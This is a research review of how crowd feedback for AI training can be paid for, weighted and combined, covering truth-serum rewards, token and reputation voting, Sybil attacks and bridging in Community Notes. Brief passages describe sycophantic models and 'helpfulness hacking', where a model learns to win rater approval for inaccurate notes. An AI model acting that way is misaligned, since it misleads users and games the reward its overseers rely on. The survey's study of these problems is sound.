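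In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They give a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, then sample 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would answer "true". The responses' truth-serum scores serve as the training reward, so the method needs no human ratings or correct answers.

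Mytsyk and colleagues prove three results by modelling each response as a participant with private information who tries to maximise the score. First, an honest prediction is optimal. Second, in a large enough group, an answer that merely follows the user scores lower on average than an honest one. Third, the responses can't raise their information score by all adopting another answering rule, although they would score just as high if they all stated the opposite of the truth. If all the responses agree with the user and correctly predict that agreement, they score zero.

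On the main test model, the share of answers that changed when a user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Results on the same test changed little for three of the four other models. In conversations where the user kept pushing back, all five models held their position for longer on average, but the gain was statistically significant for only three. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each configuration once, and their method used about eighty times as much computing as two methods that train on correct answers.

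Mytsyk and colleagues compared reward rules. The truth serum and a related rule that gives a larger reward for matching on a rare answer both reduced sycophancy. Two versions of the "robust" truth serum, which has a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups, did not. The researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers makes the difference, but note that the robust versions also gave noisier rewards. In another test, rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full score, which their theory doesn't explain.

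Neither study can show whether the methods would pick up a change in human values, because all the answers came from models. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that their reward moves a model towards the answer its own knowledge best supports, so it would preserve any error in that knowledge. It would presumably also preserve outdated values.

### Paying for contribution

Another approach is to pay people for how much their feedback improves the model. The standard measure is the Shapley value, which is the average improvement a participant brings on joining the group, taken over every order in which the participants could join. The number of possible orders grows so quickly with the size of the group that exact values are usually impractical to calculate.

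In *Crowd-SFT*, Sotiropoulos and colleagues replace this calculation with points. They divide users into groups, and each group fine-tunes its own copy of the model. With three groups, members of the group whose copy comes closest to a target get three points each, members of the next closest group get two, and members of the last group get one. The winning copy becomes the starting point for the next round.

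Sotiropoulos and colleagues' widely quoted result, a cut of up to 55% in the distance to the target, comes from an experiment without payments or users. They fine-tuned models on Reddit comments that expressed a particular emotion, then measured how far the models' own comments were from that emotion. Three rounds of training three copies and keeping the best one reduced the distance by 55% for "neutral", 20% for disappointment and 5% for nervousness, compared with training one model on all 100 examples. The result therefore supports selecting among several copies, but the experiment didn't test whether points motivate people.

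A separate simulation tested the points. Sotiropoulos and colleagues represented each user by a list of preferences for film genres, taken from a public data set, and the model by a point *M* in the same space. In each round, a group moved its copy part of the way towards the average preference of its members:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \delta\,(C - M)$$

where *C* is that average, weighted by the points each member has already earned, and δ sets the size of the step. After 100 rounds, the points correlated with estimated Shapley values, but less well as the number of users rose from 10 to 100. One reason may be that everyone in a group gets the same points, so one person's contribution is harder to detect in a larger group. Assigning users to groups at random helped, because people then shared their results with different partners over time.

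The target in this simulation was the preferences of a single user picked at random. Such a target is still an answer key, since somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement before anyone can earn points. If the target reflects last year's values, people whose values have changed pull their group away from it and tend to earn less. Their views also count for less in later rounds, because the points serve as weights. Sotiropoulos and colleagues assumed that all users were honest and consistent, and left tests with real people to future work.

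### How payment affects care and participation

Raters who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to think hard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that people who compare model answers will judge at random to save effort if nobody monitors them, even without bad intent. Rewarding volume can make this worse. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser mention that staff at Slashdot, a news site where users earned points for rating comments, sometimes saw ratings arrive faster than anyone could have read the comments.

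People seem to take more care when their pay depends on the content of their answers. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, participants scored with the truth serum spent an average of 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds for the others. In both groups, one third of the participants could win $25, so the size of the main prize doesn't explain the difference. But the truth serum normally requires people to make a prediction with every answer, which adds work to each rating.

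Some operators may be able to do without payment. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser cite a study of eBay in which users left feedback on more than half of transactions, with no direct benefit to themselves. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from ordinary chatbot users and estimating how careful each user is by showing them answers from two models, one known to be better. Comparisons from users who prefer the better model's answers count for more. This check has the same weakness as an old answer key, because users who no longer like the "better" model's style would look careless.

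There is much less evidence about who would take part. Weaver and Prelec assigned people to payment schemes after recruiting them, so their experiments can't show whom each scheme would attract or put off. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser propose balancing the budget by funding each rater's reward from the other raters. In theory, people who know that their reports are less informative than average can then expect to lose money, and may leave. People with unusual values may also lose money if the operator hasn't modelled differences in taste. If they left, the remaining raters would agree more often, which an operator could easily mistake for better feedback.

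## Identity, stake and reputation: how much each person's feedback counts

Payment helps determine who gives feedback, and a weighting rule determines how much each person's feedback counts. An operator can give everyone one vote, give people votes in proportion to their tokens, or give more weight to people whose earlier feedback was good by some standard.

| Basis for weight | What the operator must verify | What cheating costs | Whom it favours |
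|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | That every account belongs to a different person | The price of a false or borrowed identity | Large groups whose members turn up |
| Tokens held | Only the balance, which the blockchain shows | The price of the tokens, minus what they fetch afterwards | Wealthy people and early investors |
| Earned reputation | That past feedback was good | The time it takes to build a record, or the price of somebody else's account | Long-standing participants who meet the operator's standard |

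### One hundred raters

Suppose 100 people rate a model's answers. Ninety hold one token each and ten hold 50 each, which makes 590 tokens. The ten large holders have 10% of the weight with one vote per person, but 500/590, or about 85%, with one vote per token, which lets them outvote the other ninety on everything.

A common compromise, often called quadratic voting, gives each rater the square root of their tokens. A large holder then has a weight of about 7.1, and the ten together have

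$$\frac{10\sqrt{50}}{90 + 10\sqrt{50}} \approx 44\%$$

*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that this change improves two standard measures of concentration. But the improvement lasts only while each holder uses a single account. Somebody who spreads 50 tokens over 50 accounts gets a weight of 1 from each, so their total weight rises from 7.1 to 50. If the other nine don't do the same, that person's share of all the weight rises from 4% to 25%. If all ten do it, their combined share returns to 85%.

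Under plain token weighting, holders gain nothing by splitting their tokens across accounts, because 50 accounts with one token each have the same weight as one account with 50. Any rule that gives large holders less than a proportional share of the weight rewards them for doing this. An operator who wants to reduce the influence of money therefore needs proof of identity, as they would under one person, one vote.

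Some designs increase the influence of money instead. In TRUST's auditing network, Huang and colleagues give people with larger stakes a better chance of a committee seat and also weight the committee's votes by stake. If the 100 raters staked all their tokens, the ten large holders would have, on average, about 99% of the voting weight on a committee of five. Even a single large holder on a committee with four small holders would have 93%, enough to pass an item alone.

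### How concentrated token votes are

The best evidence on token voting comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, most of which vote on financial software and funds, not on AI. Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, studied 570 of them between July 2020 and September 2024. In the median week with a vote, 28 accounts took part. The three largest voters cast 68% of the votes on average.

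Turnout is also low when measured in tokens. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 organisations and found a median turnout of 4.3% of all tokens. Many holders delegate their votes to a representative, which saves them work but concentrates power further. The largest delegate had a median of 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest had 98%. In 24 of the 38 organisations where the comparison was possible, one delegate had enough votes to meet the quorum, the minimum turnout that makes a vote valid. A delegate who meets the quorum can still lose the vote, and the study found no evidence either way on whether large delegates act together.

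These organisations are more unequal than the 100 raters in the example. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everybody has the same amount, towards 1, where one holder has everything. It is 0.75 for the example, while *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports values above 0.94 for voting power in several major organisations. This is partly due to how tokens are usually issued. Founders often reserve some for contributors and investors, and users tend to receive them in proportion to the money they put in (*Slaying the Dragon*, 2025). Having several feedback schemes would not necessarily spread power more widely, since *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) found the same accounts holding voting tokens in more than one project.

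Account data can overstate how concentrated token ownership is, because an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers in one account. It can also understate it, because one person may own many accounts. Still, the figures are strong evidence against assuming that tradable tokens will stay spread among raters.

Tradable tokens also let an outsider buy votes shortly before a decision and sell them afterwards. Han and colleagues suggest making people lock up their tokens for a time, so that anyone who harms the project shares the loss. In their data, organisations that tied votes to such staking grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week, measured by the assets that users deposited. This protection seems weaker for AI feedback, because a group that wants a chatbot to favour its politics may be willing to hold the tokens for years, and the token's price may not fall if the group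 succeeds.

### One person with many accounts

Counting people equally removes the advantage of money, but lets one person gain influence by posing as many participants, which is called a Sybil attack. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reviews the defences, beginning with a proof by the computer scientist John Douceur. He showed that nobody can rule out such attacks without either a central authority to vouch for identities or unrealistic assumptions about attackers' resources. This is awkward for projects that want to avoid a central authority, and each of their substitutes has a drawback.

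Deposits are the simplest substitute. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that letting anyone submit training data invites Sybil attacks, and propose requiring stakes to deter them. If each account needs a $20 deposit, 50 accounts tie up $1,000. But an attacker who isn't caught gets the deposits back and loses only the interest, about $50 a year at 5%. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies what each additional identity really costs when entry depends on a resource. A larger deposit deters more attackers but also excludes poorer raters, so influence again depends on money.

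In a vouching network, acquaintances vouch for each other. A program such as SybilRank starts from a few accounts known to be genuine and takes short random walks along the resulting links. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another, but has to fool real people to get links from genuine accounts. If there are few such links, the walks rarely reach the fakes. The cryptocurrency G1 uses a vouching network in which existing members certify new ones. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) examines its rules about timing and the shape of the network.

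Vouching is better at showing that somebody exists than that they have only one account. *Personhood credentials* (2024) points out that a person can collect credentials from separate social circles. People with few connections may get none. The network also records who knows whom, which some raters will want to keep private.

The remaining option is to check bodies or documents. A government can issue one credential per citizen, and the company behind World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, issues one per iris. Zero-knowledge proofs can let people show that they hold a credential without revealing which one, so a feedback scheme needn't learn a rater's name. The issuer still has to examine the person, though. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) relies on trusted authorities to attest that a participant is unique,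 which brings back the kind of authority that Douceur's proof shows is needed.

People also can't replace an iris after a leak, as they can a password. In November 2025 Thailand's data regulator ordered World to delete 1.2 million iris scans that people had given in exchange for cryptocurrency, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). Other countries had already banned the project. *Personhood credentials* adds that biometric systems may make more mistakes with some demographic groups than others. In a feedback scheme, such mistakes would shut out people from those groups.

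Even a perfect check that each account belongs to a different person doesn't stop a few people from later controlling many accounts. Idena, a blockchain that started in 2019, gave one account to each person who regularly passed a test designed to be easy for humans and hard for machines. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how "puppeteers" soon gathered real people into hidden pools, at best paying them to keep passing the test. The paper found that by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes more generally that the guarantees from such checks hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential, or have automated agents produce it.

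### Real people who ask a chatbot

A person can also keep control of their account and let an AI do the judging. Until recently, estimates of how often paid participants do this came from surveys or unreliable detection programs. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their records on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly.

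Although 68% of the workers had used it on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The rate didn't rise detectably over that time. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Some details are less reassuring for a scheme that collects values. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or preference. Choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats that model training relies on, were involved in 53%. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see the use of other chatbots, which three quarters of these workers used more than once a month.

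Survey platforms seem to differ enormously in how many participants use AI to write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. From signs such as pasted text, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI for at least one written answer, against 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not be certain who had used AI. They also found that 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some people had several accounts. When they asked another Prolific group not to use AI, they found no sign of it. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the answers got worse.

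*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 people. Of the 100 researchers with experience of collecting written answers from crowds, 44 said they had seen AI-generated ones. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

An open scheme that pays strangers in tokens could end up nearer to either platform. The risk goes beyond the loss of human effort. People who consult the same chatbot tend to give similar answers, so they would do well under any rule that rewards agreement. If enough raters relied on a chatbot, the developer would be training the new model on the values of an older one.

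### A reputation score with decay

Since a few workers account for most AI use on Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many tasks. Reputation scores do this, and most let old behaviour fade. In TRUST, each vote changes a person's score *r* as follows:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{old}} + \gamma c$$

Here *c* is 1 if the vote matched the consensus and 0 if it didn't. Huang and colleagues set γ at 0.1, so the effect of each vote halves after about seven more votes. Over time the score settles around the share of votes that match. TRUST uses the score to set the chance of losing a deposit after a vote against the consensus, from 20% for a perfect score to 50% for a score of zero. Alsagheer and colleagues would go further and weight raters' feedback by their past reliability.

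A good score takes time to earn, but its owner can misuse it, because a perfect score is still 0.73 after three bad votes. If bad scores persist but new accounts start with a good one, anyone with a bad score will open another account. Prost cites work showing that communities where pseudonyms are easy to create therefore have to distrust newcomers. This distrust is a problem when values change, since newcomers include young adults and others whose views the existing raters may not share.

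### Trust that flows through a network

Reputation can also come from who trusts whom. EigenTrust, which its inventors designed for file-sharing networks, divides each participant's trust among the others in proportion to their good experiences with them. A participant's overall score is then

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i t_i c_{ij} + a p_j$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. The program starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they stop changing. Trust from highly trusted people therefore counts for more. In each round a fraction *a* of all trust goes back to a few participants whom the operator trusted from the start, and $p_j$ is *j*'s share of that.

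This last term protects against rings of fake accounts. Suppose *a* is 0.15 and the accounts in a ring trust only one another, but have fooled an honest participant into passing them 0.2% of all trust in each round. The ring's total *T* satisfies $T = 0.85(T + 0.2\%)$, which gives about 1.1%, however many accounts the ring has. If *a* were zero, trust would flow into the ring and never leave, and the ring would eventually collect nearly all of it.

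The protection depends on someone choosing the first trusted participants. Prost cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that no symmetric reputation function, meaning one that treats all participants alike, is safe from Sybil attacks, but that some asymmetric functions are.

EigenKarma, a system that AI safety volunteers built for online communities, calculates trust separately for each user, so nobody has to decide centrally whose votes count. People you upvote gain your trust, and so, to a lesser degree, do the people they upvote. A million votes from unknown accounts make no difference to what you see. This works well for deciding what one person reads, but a shared model needs a single weight for each rater, and somebody would have to decide whose point of view to use. The system also exposes private information, because anyone can open a new account, upvote one person and see roughly whom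 that person trusts.

Prost's own design, MagMell, combines several reputation signals by taking the lowest instead of the average. If an account scores 0.9 on two signals and 0.1 on a third, its average is 0.63 but its lowest is 0.1, so inflating one or two signals achieves little. In simulations with made-up data, fake networks lost rank once their activity went beyond a small scale, but honest accounts' ranks also followed their quality less closely.

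### When reputation protects old values

Paying for agreement can hide a change of opinion by giving people a reason to misreport their views. A reputation score based on agreement can delay the change's effect on the result even if everyone votes honestly. In the example of the teenager's question about drugs, A is refusing and B is answering frankly. Suppose everyone starts with a score of 1, the TRUST formula sets the weight of each vote, and A has the majority. After ten votes on questions like this, B's supporters each have a score of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and A's supporters still have 1. B then needs the support of 74% of raters to win, and after 20 votes it needs 89%.

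This is close to a worst case. If only one question in ten is contested and B's supporters match the consensus on the rest, their scores stay around 0.9 and B needs only 53%. A sudden change of opinion also affects the result more easily than a slow one, because people who have just switched to B still have nearly full weight. The danger is greatest when a scheme asks mostly about disputed values and opinion moves gradually.

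Faster decay doesn't solve this. It helps B's supporters recover after B wins, but it also lowers their scores faster before then. With γ at 0.3, ten votes against the consensus would reduce their scores to 0.03. Periodically moving all scores towards a neutral value would weaken the old majority's advantage, but it would also raise spammers' scores.

Reputation can be based on random audits instead of agreement. If somebody clicks through 50 ratings without reading, an auditor who checks 5% of ratings at random has a 92% chance of checking at least one of them. The auditor can ask the rater for reasons, or show them the same pair of answers again. Slashdot used a related method, in which some users judged the moderation decisions of others. Audits can show carelessness, but they can't show that a considered opinion is wrong. An auditor who marks down unfamiliar opinions would again be penalising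 raters for disagreeing.

Separate scores for separate subjects would limit the damage. Alsagheer and colleagues suggest ranking raters by specialisation as well as reliability, so a pharmacist could earn extra weight on whether an answer gives the right dose but not on how frank it should be. But many ratings cover both questions at once, and each score would be based on fewer votes, making it less reliable.

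An operator could also use reputation only to exclude careless raters and give everyone else an equal vote. People who changed their minds early would then keep their full weight, as long as the test for carelessness doesn't depend on how often they disagree with others. The operator would still need some protection against people with many accounts.

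## Combining judgements that disagree

Even if every careful rater gets an equal vote, someone still has to turn conflicting votes into one training signal. The usual method trains a single reward model on everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. This amounts to a particular voting rule, and other rules can produce different answers from the same ratings.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

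Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule as the Borda count, a long-studied way of running elections. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all *m* − 1 alternatives:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(\text{a rater prefers } a \text{ to } b)$$

They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers in exactly this order. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn evenly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

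Suppose raters compare three replies to the teenager who asks about drugs: a refusal, a frank reply with safety warnings, and a frank reply without them. Sixty per cent rank the replies in that order, from best to worst. The other 40 per cent like the reply with warnings best and the refusal least.

| Reply | Preferred to the refusal | Preferred to the frank reply with warnings | Preferred to the frank reply without warnings | Borda count |
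|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Frank, with warnings | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Frank, without warnings | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters like the refusal best, but the reward model gives its highest score to the frank reply with warnings. If the developer had left out the reply without warnings, the refusal would have won by 60 to 40. Adding an answer that every rater considers worse than another can therefore change the winner, so whoever chooses the answers to compare has some control over the result.

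The Borda count also does not measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. The few who need the grant would lose a great deal if the chatbot stopped mentioning it, but each of their comparisons counts the same as anyone else's. The researchers proved that no method can always identify, from comparisons alone, the answer with the greatest average benefit.

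Pooling does rank answers by average benefit when people's deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. This is a reasonable description of careless mistakes, but a much worse one of disagreements about values, because the same people tend to dislike the same kinds of answer.

A developer can at least detect that raters are applying different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible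 scores, which is wide when raters' standards conflict. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut the 25% error rate to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

### A random rater for every question

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a system that picks a rater at random for every question and follows that rater's choice. They mainly assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of the answers, and that the mix of questions in training matches the mix in use. The equivalence holds on average over all the questions, so the two systems may differ on any single one.

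This is compatible with the Borda result, which concerns the highest-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts, as in the earlier example with β at 1. At a much lower β, people who prefer the less popular answer lose nearly all the share they would have had under random choice.

Random choice also ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all the achievable benefit if a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. They didn't find such an extreme pattern in four sets of real choices, which covered allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, whom a self-driving car should save, and answers from language models. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers would still have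 been worse off under pooling than if the model had chosen at random.

Their remedy is a floor, a level of welfare that the result may not push anyone below. Mathematically, this is like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In their calculations the floor protected everyone but lowered the average benefit, mainly because accommodating a small number of people left less benefit for the rest. To set such a floor, an operator must know which ratings came from the same person, and pooling discards that information. The calculations reduced each answer to 15 features, and the researchers didn't train a language model under the rule.

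### How bridging picks a different winner

Suppose that raters approve or disapprove of each answer separately, and that they fall into two groups that usually disagree.

| Answer | Approval in group 1 (70% of raters) | Approval in group 2 (30% of raters) | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Pooling picks X, because 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. Bridging picks Y, which most people in both groups approve of.

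Community Notes applies this idea without asking anyone which group they belong to. It codes a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- $i_u$ is the rater's generosity, which is high for people who rate most notes as helpful.
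- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.
- $i_n$, the note's intercept, is the approval that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.

A program searches for the numbers that best predict all the ratings at once. People who rate the same notes alike end up close together on the scale, which turns out to roughly match the political left and right.

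To apply the formula to the example, put group 1 at +1 and group 2 at −1, and let μ be 0.15 and every $i_u$ zero. The approval rates then give

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{X, group 1:}\quad & 0.90 = 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.40\\
\text{X, group 2:}\quad & 0.10 = 0.15 + 0.35 - 0.40\\
\text{Y, both groups:}\quad & 0.60 = 0.15 + 0.45 + 0
\end{aligned}$$

X has an intercept of 0.35 and Y has 0.45. The basic rule publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), so only Y appears. The model attributes Group 1's enthusiasm for X to the viewpoint term, which doesn't count towards the threshold.

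The result in this example depends on where the scale's zero is placed. The same approval rates fit just as well with group 1 at +0.6 and group 2 at −1.4, which puts the average rater at zero. X's intercept is then 0.51, so X passes after all. In practice, penalties on large values determine where the zero falls, and the program balances these penalties against the accuracy of its predictions. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the one on positions, so the program attributes approval to viewpoint where it can. Still, the relative size of the groups can affect the outcome, so bridging is less immune to majorities than the simple example suggests. The platform has added further checks, including one that holds back notes whose position is too far from zero.

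The penalties also pull the intercept of a note with few ratings towards zero. A note effectively needs ten ratings before the public can see it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten.

A single scale can miss some disagreements. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million raters and placed each rater on two scales instead of one. The first ran from political left to right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and adding it improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, the platform had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

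Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since their intercepts were low whether the system used one scale or two. But a system with one scale doesn't record that these notes had strong support from people at one end of the second scale. It also can't detect agreement between people who share a party but differ in how much they trust institutions. Designers of a bridging system therefore have to decide which disagreements are worth bridging, and people who rate a chatbot's answers may divide along lines that have little to do with party politics.

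### Training a model to bridge

Li and colleagues propose using the intercept as the reward in reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first predict how various kinds of rater would judge a draft. The system would then calculate the draft's intercept from those predicted ratings and train the language model to write drafts with higher intercepts. In the example, this would push the model towards answers like Y, whereas ordinary pooling would push it towards X.

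Li and colleagues, who include staff of Community Notes, warn that a simple version would soon settle on one safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding drafts that try a new style or line of research. They also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade raters with differing views without being accurate. More capable models could make this worse, because they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

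CN Grok, which already drafts notes on X, is the closest system in use to this proposal. Miller and colleagues don't specify the reward used to train it, so it is unclear whether it learned from predicted intercepts. A second specially trained Grok model predicts whether a draft will pass and filters out weak ones, which is similar to what a reward model does.

In June 2026 the automated writer that includes both models proposed 41% of all notes, but its notes received only 22% of ratings. Of those ratings, 29% went to notes that eventually passed, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers. These results are good, but they reflect the whole system, which also uses a standard Grok model, chooses which posts to write about, and deletes unpromising notes after as few as three ratings. The figures therefore don't isolate the contribution of CN Grok's training.

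A model with careful instructions and no such training can already do well. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on the platform for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller at both extremes, especially on the right.

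Even so, the platform published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. Measuring what community training adds would require comparing a community-trained writer with one like this under equal conditions.

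Feedback can also improve a text without retraining. In February 2026 the platform introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, and notes revised more often improved more. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. One likely reason is a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

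The AI adopted 38% of criticisms of sources but only 1% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgement. That may be right for fact-checking, but a general assistant that learned from feedback this way would ignore most of what its raters said about values.

### Speed, coverage and accuracy

AI writers have made Community Notes faster. When the main automated writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the automated writer was first 60% of the time. Many posts still wait hours for a note, because the median post in the largest feed available to AI writers was already about three hours old when it arrived. Miller and colleagues also report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after the platform admitted AI writers. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no notes proposed by humans, and 30% had none proposed by AI.

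Only about 10% of proposed notes reach the public, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share had been falling since May 2024. Some published notes disappear when later ratings break the consensus, and this happens more often on high-stakes topics.

The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from notes about facts that experts can check. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, and another that found reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once it had a note. But they judge their own AI writer by the ratings its notes receive, which can't show whether a model has learned to win approval for inaccurate notes.

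### When the minority is right

Bridging can keep a true statement from being published because one side dislikes it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, cites a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not get enough agreement to be published. The Center is a campaign group critical of the platform, but the result is what one would expect from the formula.

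Pooling would often treat a minority worse than bridging does. Suppose group 2 is right about something, and 90% of its members approve of an answer but only 10% of group 1 do. The answer's overall approval is 34%, compared with 66% for X. With the groups at +1 and −1, though, its intercept is 0.35, the same as X's. Under bridging, the smaller group has as much power to block an answer as the larger one, but neither can get its favourite published alone.

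This also affects how bridging responds when values change. Suppose 10% of each group initially approves of a frank answer. If approval in group 2 rises to 90%, the intercept rises by 0.40 but overall approval rises by only 24 percentage points. If approval rises to 90% in group 1 instead, the intercept again rises by 0.40, but overall approval rises by 56 points. Bridging therefore registers a change sooner than pooling does if it starts in the minority, and later if it starts in the majority. In either case, bridging publishes nothing until approval in the other group has also risen somewhat.

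Community Notes can wait for agreement more easily than a chatbot can. If no note wins enough support, the post stays as it was, but a chatbot has to give the teenager some reply, and even a refusal takes a side. An operator could limit the damage by using expert checks for factual claims and keeping bridging for questions of tone or value. Andreou and Sirivianos mention another option from a 2026 study, which is to weight raters by proven reliability instead of agreement, but this too would help mainly with factual claims.

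### Several reward models for one population

An operator can also keep the disagreement instead of resolving it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models that together reproduce the split among raters. If 66% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with about 66% of the total weight should score A higher. The researchers call this pairwise calibration and measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

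If 66% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a single reward model that always picks the majority's choice overstates support for A by 34 percentage points, while three equally weighted models, two of which pick A, are off by less than one. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of models needed is roughly proportional to one divided by the error the operator permits, and doesn't depend on the number of raters. They also proved that the operator can remove models that represent extreme views with a limited loss of accuracy.

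The method doesn't need to know who gave which rating, so it would suit a scheme that protects raters' privacy. It does need several people to judge each pair, and it must record how they split, not only the majority's choice. Training adds reward models in steps. The first learns from the observed splits, and each later one learns from the error the earlier ones leave. After each step, the program adjusts the weights of all the models.

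Halpern and colleagues tested this on four data sets, three with human ratings and one with scores from other models. Sets of two to four reward models matched the raters' divisions better than any single model that always picks the same side could, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is fairly easy to beat because it ignores the probability that an ordinary reward model predicts for each choice. If the developer used that probability instead of just the higher score, a single model could come much closer to a 66% split. An advantage of using several models is that each one ranks answers from a consistent point of view. The operator could show users answers from all of them, let each user pick one, or choose between them at random according to their weights.

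Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, divide the people themselves into groups. Each participant's value system consists of the weights they give to different values and their view of how well each option serves those values. A participant also has a tolerance, which limits how far from their own view an agreement may be. In every round, each participant's current position $x_i$ moves as follows:

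$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} (x_j - x_i) + \alpha \nabla u_i(x_i)$$

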